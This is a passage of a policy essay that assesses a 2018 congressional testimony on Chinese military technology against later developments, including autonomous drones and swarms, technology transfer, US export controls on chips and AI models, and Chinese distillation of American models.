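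A dispute in 2026 tested the moral contrast more directly. The American AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. The appeals ruling still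 stood in mid-November.

The government's refusal does not prove that it plans to let Claude choose targets. But Nurkin had said Americans "as a society" were not interested in developing such weapons, and here a supplier wanted the limit and the government rejected it. Deal was right that Americans would argue about the ethics at length. The clearest remaining difference is that an American company can refuse the military's terms and go to court, which would be very hard for a Chinese company.

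### Escalation among machines

Commissioner Larry Wortzel raised the possibility of weapons that wait underground or on the seabed until they receive a signal, and called them highly escalatory. Nurkin agreed there was a problem and asked how anyone would manage escalation if a group of autonomous vehicles appeared in the South China Sea. "I don't know if we know how to do ..." he said. He was as worried about American systems as Chinese ones, and mentioned US programmes to station hundreds of underwater vehicles in advance. Such vehicles are also deniable, so a government might not know whom to warn or punish.

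Two incidents suggest that uncrewed machines can sometimes make a crisis easier to contain. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an unarmed American underwater glider in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

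In both cases, though, people had hours or days to decide. Two groups of armed autonomous vehicles might react to each other within seconds, each following rules the other side had never seen. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover drones or underwater vehicles.

### The balance in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models available to the public in December 2026. The best Chinese models are some months behind. The American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so public comparisons probably understate their lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back as much. China has therefore not overtaken the United States in AI generally. But a lead of some months may matter little for weapons, which usually take years to reach the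 troops.

Nurkin's later work dealt with this delay on the American side. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, published by the Atlantic Council in 2023, he and Julia Siegel urged the Pentagon to experiment more and adopt such systems faster. He now wrote more about American adoption than Chinese investment, but this looks like a change of emphasis, since he had already distinguished between leading in core concepts and leading in military uses.

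A Reuters investigation of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records found a systematic Chinese effort to put the country's AI models into military equipment (Taipei Times, 2025). It described the P60, a vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. The P60 uses AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. It is a modest step towards the "driverless tanks" that Shea asked about in 2018.

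Swarm technology has advanced since the 2017 test. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed the Atlas system, which operates a swarm using a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, CETC, the company behind the 119 drones, wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. The company also warned against being impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, and listed survivability and decision-making among the things that matter in battle. The warning is sensible and also applies to CETC's own 2017 test.

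Much of the PLA's other drone work involves less autonomy. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) describes three types of air force drone that supply intelligence to the army, navy and missile force. One, the GJ-3A, is a larger relative of the Wing Loong, which China was already exporting when Nurkin testified. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) has footage of army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat. There is no sign in either case that the drones chose their own targets.

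There is still no combat evidence on how well Chinese swarms work, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Foreign buyers have used Chinese armed drones in battle, including Iraq against Islamic State and the United Arab Emirates in Libya, but human operators flew them remotely. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to judge. Outsiders may learn more from China's civilian drone makers and research institutes, whose data the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends as a guide to future military technology.

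The PLA is trying to make up for its lack of experience by studying the war in Ukraine. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls the PLA's effort the most systematic of any outside power, but the PLA can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting.

China's command system may be a bigger obstacle. In November 2026, writers in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command. They cited Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let officers make battlefield decisions themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). Deal had expected the Party's distrust of its soldiers to make autonomous weapons more attractive.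 That distrust could also make them less attractive, because a swarm that picks its own targets takes the decision away from headquarters, as a junior officer acting alone does.

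## Technology transfer, the recommendations and what Congress did

Nurkin believed that China's weapons had improved so quickly partly because China was good at acquiring foreign technology, much of it legally. He wrote that theft and espionage still worked well, but he also listed seven "predominantly licit" routes that he considered vital to the PLA's modernization: research agreements between governments or universities, Chinese students in the United States, delegation visits, published material, conferences and trade shows, China's space programme (which serves both civilian and military users), and joint ventures with Western companies.

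Legal technology transfers are harder to deal with than theft, which governments can prosecute. Stopping a university from signing a research contract that the law permits takes new rules, which also hinder ordinary science and trade.

Nurkin's main example was a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney. In April 2017 CETC, the state-owned company that flew the 119 drones two months later, agreed to put $20 million into the centre over five years. (The figure comes from the university, so it is probably in Australian dollars, which are worth about a quarter less than US dollars.) The centre would work on big data, quantum computing, AI, robots that map their surroundings, and advanced electronics. Nurkin said that all of these had important defence applications, which is true, but it is also true of much of electrical engineering. The example shows that a Chinese arms maker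 could openly pay for access to foreign research, but not that any of the centre's research was used in a weapon. The centre was less than a year old when he testified.

Nurkin's figures were less useful. China's science ministry said in January 2017 that it had scientific relations with 158 countries and regions, and formal accords with 111 of them. The United States itself signed one in 1979, and readers can't tell from the number of agreements what technology changed hands. The American security report he relied on covered a whole region, not just China.

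The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had access to classified material, provided better support in January 2019. It partly credited China's military progress to laws that made foreign companies share know-how in exchange for access to the Chinese market, Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

### What the United States should build

Nurkin recommended eight kinds of capability:

- unmanned aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles
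- air and missile defences with plenty of ammunition and a low cost per shot
- hypersonic glide vehicles
- reusable rockets for launching satellites
- microsatellites
- navigation that works without GPS
- electronic warfare systems that adapt to what they meet
- advanced sensors

Nurkin wanted the Pentagon to begin by deciding which military competitions mattered most, and suggested the four he had described earlier. But he did not rank the eight capabilities or say how much money any of them should get. Work on parts of the list was already well under way. SpaceX had reused a rocket booster in March 2017, almost a year before the hearing. In 2019 the Pentagon set up the Space Development Agency to put hundreds of small satellites into low orbit, and the first were launched in April 2023.

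Nurkin suggested defending against missiles cheaply with railguns, lasers and guns that fire hypervelocity projectiles (small guided shells that fly much faster than ordinary ones). His own statement gave a strong reason to doubt the railgun. He quoted a *Popular Mechanics* report that the gun needed 25 megawatts, enough for almost 19,000 homes, and that only the Zumwalt-class destroyers could supply it. The US Navy had planned 32 of these ships but bought three.

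The navy stopped funding the railgun in 2021, after about 16 years and $500 million. Besides the power problem, the barrels wore out quickly. In December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleship with a railgun among its planned weapons, but none has been built, so the announcement is weak evidence of a revival. The projectile designed for the railgun did better, because existing guns could fire it. In September 2020 an army howitzer used one to shoot down a drone standing in for a cruise missile.

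Nurkin also suggested building interceptors with allies. Raytheon had Israeli and Polish partners on its cheaper interceptors, and he thought Japan, South Korea and Australia might join similar projects. He hoped this would also strengthen the alliances. In May 2024 the United States and Japan agreed to develop an interceptor meant to hit glide vehicles in mid-flight. They expect to finish it in the 2030s at a cost of more than $3 billion. The project fits his advice on allies much better than his advice on cost.

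### Five supporting technologies

These capabilities depend on more basic technologies, and Nurkin named five. He put AI first, and his most detailed example was "cognitive" electronic warfare. A conventional jammer compares an incoming radar signal with a library of known radars and applies a prepared response, so it may have no good response to a radar that isn't in the library. A cognitive system would work out what an unfamiliar radar was doing and devise a countermeasure on the spot. Citing colleagues at Jane's, Nurkin predicted that this would give the United States a "decisive advantage". China could build such systems too, so the advantage would depend on which side learned faster.

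The second technology was power and energy storage. A drone that carries more sensors needs more electricity, and a heavier battery shortens its flight. The others were information security, advanced materials (for example, lighter armour for tanks) and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing.

On information security, Nurkin recommended investing in quantum encryption and perhaps blockchain to keep pace with China. The US government has instead mostly backed new mathematical codes that run on ordinary computers and that quantum computers should be unable to break. It published the first standards for these codes in August 2024. Quantum encryption protects messages with the physics of single particles and needs special equipment, and the National Security Agency has advised against using it for national security systems.

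### Protecting technology that companies invent

Nurkin wanted the government to set up working groups across several industries, including cars, energy and arms. The groups would agree on which technologies needed protection, then write guidelines to help companies anticipate theft. American officials would meanwhile try to persuade allies, especially in Asia, to see the threat the same way, because China could often buy in Germany or Japan what it could not buy in the United States.

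The Jane's report went further than the testimony, proposing a joint task force, special representatives and tighter vetting of visa applicants. But participants in a workshop held for the report warned that stricter visa rules push talented people to go home. That would help China, since Nurkin counted the return of Chinese scientists among its advantages in AI.

The State Department did tighten visas in June 2018, a month after the report came out, limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas. The White House had already announced a review of visas for foreign science students in its National Security Strategy of December 2017, so the timing is weak evidence that Jane's had any influence. More Chinese-born scientists left the United States after 2018, which gives the workshop's worry some support, but criminal investigations of researchers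 were probably a bigger reason for leaving than visas.

At the hearing, Commissioner Michael Wessel asked about two reforms that Congress was then debating, one to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the other to export controls. Nurkin answered that both tools should be used, but that technology moves too quickly for fixed lists. Officials might control a technology one day and find a year later that China's priorities had changed. He therefore wanted more frequent reviews and better intelligence about which technologies China was seeking.

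Wessel pressed Nurkin, noting that CFIUS was focused on semiconductors and not necessarily on AI, and asked what changes could help. "I don't know if I have the specific answer, to be very frank," Nurkin replied. He suggested using AI to spot Chinese acquisitions before they happened, but did not propose an amendment that the commissioners could recommend to Congress.

Deal, a fellow panelist, said that existing controls mainly protected hardware, while China thought the competition would centre on information. Hicks, also on the panel, was more comfortable with CFIUS than with export controls, and wanted it to work faster. She pointed out that American barriers to selling drones had sent buyers to China and Israel, and thought that exporting weapons gives a country more say over how others use them. Nurkin added that foreign buyers now expected American arms companies to share technology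 and production, at a time when Washington was trying to keep technology from China.

### Advice that Congress could use

Nurkin mentioned Congress once in his written recommendations, in a list of bodies that should work with allies. He proposed no bill, budget figure or deadline. That is understandable, since the Commission had asked him only for "high-level" advice, but the other two witnesses gave more concrete advice.

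Deal recommended that Congress require the Pentagon to report regularly on how it was carrying out the new National Defense Strategy, using measures of success that Congress would choose. She wanted to know, for example, whether American weapons were pushing China to spend more on defence and less on attack. Congress could write this requirement into law fairly easily, but the weapons' effect would be harder to measure because China might change its spending for other reasons.

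Nurkin raised a similar idea when he asked how the United States could draw China into competitions China would lose. If American ships carried more anti-ship missiles, he said, Chinese ships would have to carry more defensive weapons and would have less room for offensive ones. This suggestion, one of his more useful, isn't in his written statement.

Hicks concentrated on allies, whom she called America's "center of gravity" in Asia. Her requests to Congress included paying to harden American bases, no longer treating overseas bases as a drain on domestic ones, and helping to develop a trade policy for the region. She argued that the trade policy was needed because warnings alone would not persuade countries to give up profitable business with China: "you can't beat something with nothing." Restricting trade to protect technology, as Nurkin and Deal both wanted, has the same weakness unless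 Washington offers something in return.

### Getting technology companies to work with the Pentagon

Bartholomew asked whether China might press American companies to refuse work for the US government. Nurkin said it was possible, but he saw a bigger risk in the Pentagon's failure to engage with the technology industry. Military contracts were slow, and he thought their profit margins were probably unattractive to technology firms. He said this was changing.

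His remedy was wider use of other transaction authority, a legal power that lets the Pentagon make agreements outside the usual procurement rules. Under such an agreement, a company can build a prototype without adopting the special accounting systems that many defence contracts require, and can negotiate who owns the resulting technology. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can move to production without a second competition, provided it chose the company competitively. However, officials often get less information about costs and so may overpay.

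The Pentagon's spending on prototypes through other transaction agreements rose from about $1.4 billion in the 2016 fiscal year to $3.7 billion in 2018. Total spending through these agreements reached roughly $16 billion in 2020, inflated by Covid-19 vaccine contracts. The growth closely matches Nurkin's advice, but it started before he spoke, and Congress had already made the Pentagon's prototype authority permanent in 2015. In June 2025 the Pentagon used one of these agreements, worth up to $200 million, to buy AI prototypes from OpenAI.

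Nurkin's explanation for the poor relationship was incomplete. In April 2018, two months after the hearing, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees objected on moral grounds, which faster procurement would not have addressed. The 2026 dispute over Claude was also about how the Pentagon might use it.

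### The Commission's report and the August 2018 laws

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* (2018) has 26 entries, and none mentions AI, drones, satellites or hypersonic weapons. Only two came from the military modernization chapter, which covered the subject of Nurkin's hearing. In those, the Commission asked for a report on China's coast guard, which by then reported to the Central Military Commission, and asked Congress to consider sanctions on companies and individuals helping to militarize the South China Sea.

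Three recommendations in other chapters come closer to his advice:

| No. | What the Commission recommended | Overlap with Nurkin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | An official audit of US-China technical cooperation, including whether China's military benefits from research paid for by American taxpayers | His concern about research agreements |
| 11 | Work with allies on screening Chinese investments and limiting exports of technology with military uses | His call for a shared approach with allies |
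| 21 | A report on whether export controls work properly when they treat Hong Kong separately from China | His general concern about technology leaking |

Recommendation 11 most closely matches Nurkin's testimony, but Deal and Hicks had also urged cooperation with allies, so its wording can't be traced to him. The Commission also held other hearings that year. His testimony may have helped persuade commissioners that the problem was urgent without shaping the recommendations.

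Congress had already acted on investment and exports when the list appeared in November. On 13 August 2018 President Trump signed a defence bill containing laws on both. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended the reach of CFIUS, which had mostly been limited to reviewing deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. It could now also review some smaller stakes, such as those that gave the investor a board seat or access to technical secrets, in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

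The Export Control Reform Act required a "regular, ongoing" process, involving several departments, to identify emerging technologies that needed controls. Nurkin had told Wessel he wanted a very similar process. But Senator John Cornyn and his co-sponsors had introduced the investment bill in November 2017, and members of the House introduced the export control bill on 15 February 2018, the day of the hearing. So Nurkin can't have inspired either bill, and there is no public sign that he changed their wording.

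The new process was also slow, even though the law required officials to keep reviewing their lists, which Nurkin had rightly said go out of date. The Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, including AI, in November 2018. Its first control on AI software under the law, in January 2020, covered only a narrow type of program for analysing aerial and satellite images. In 2021 the Commission's staff criticised the department for its lack of progress.

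### Chips, models and distillation

In October 2022, the Commerce Department introduced the controls that mattered most for AI, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Wessel had worried that Washington was watching semiconductors instead of AI, but these controls restricted semiconductors in order to hold back Chinese AI. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Nurkin had asked for this kind of cooperation, although the United States acted first and persuaded its allies afterwards.

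Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing slightly weaker chips for China, so the department tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025, however, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Nurkin had wanted controls that could change quickly, but he did not discuss the risk that a government might also loosen them quickly, for money or as part of a trade negotiation.

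Washington has since applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the episode. Such controls are flexible, but companies can't easily plan around them when they appear and disappear within three weeks.

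None of these measures deals well with distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Distillation requires no investment that CFIUS could review and no copy of the American model. It does require chips for training, but far fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch. Deal's complaint that the controls were designed for hardware applies closely here.

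On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. It therefore falls between theft and the legal routes on Nurkin's list. The industry working groups he proposed might help, because a developer that spreads its questions across several American companies is easier to detect if those companies share information.

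Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. In the same article, an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, China would keep much of its progress even if American companies blocked distillation completely.
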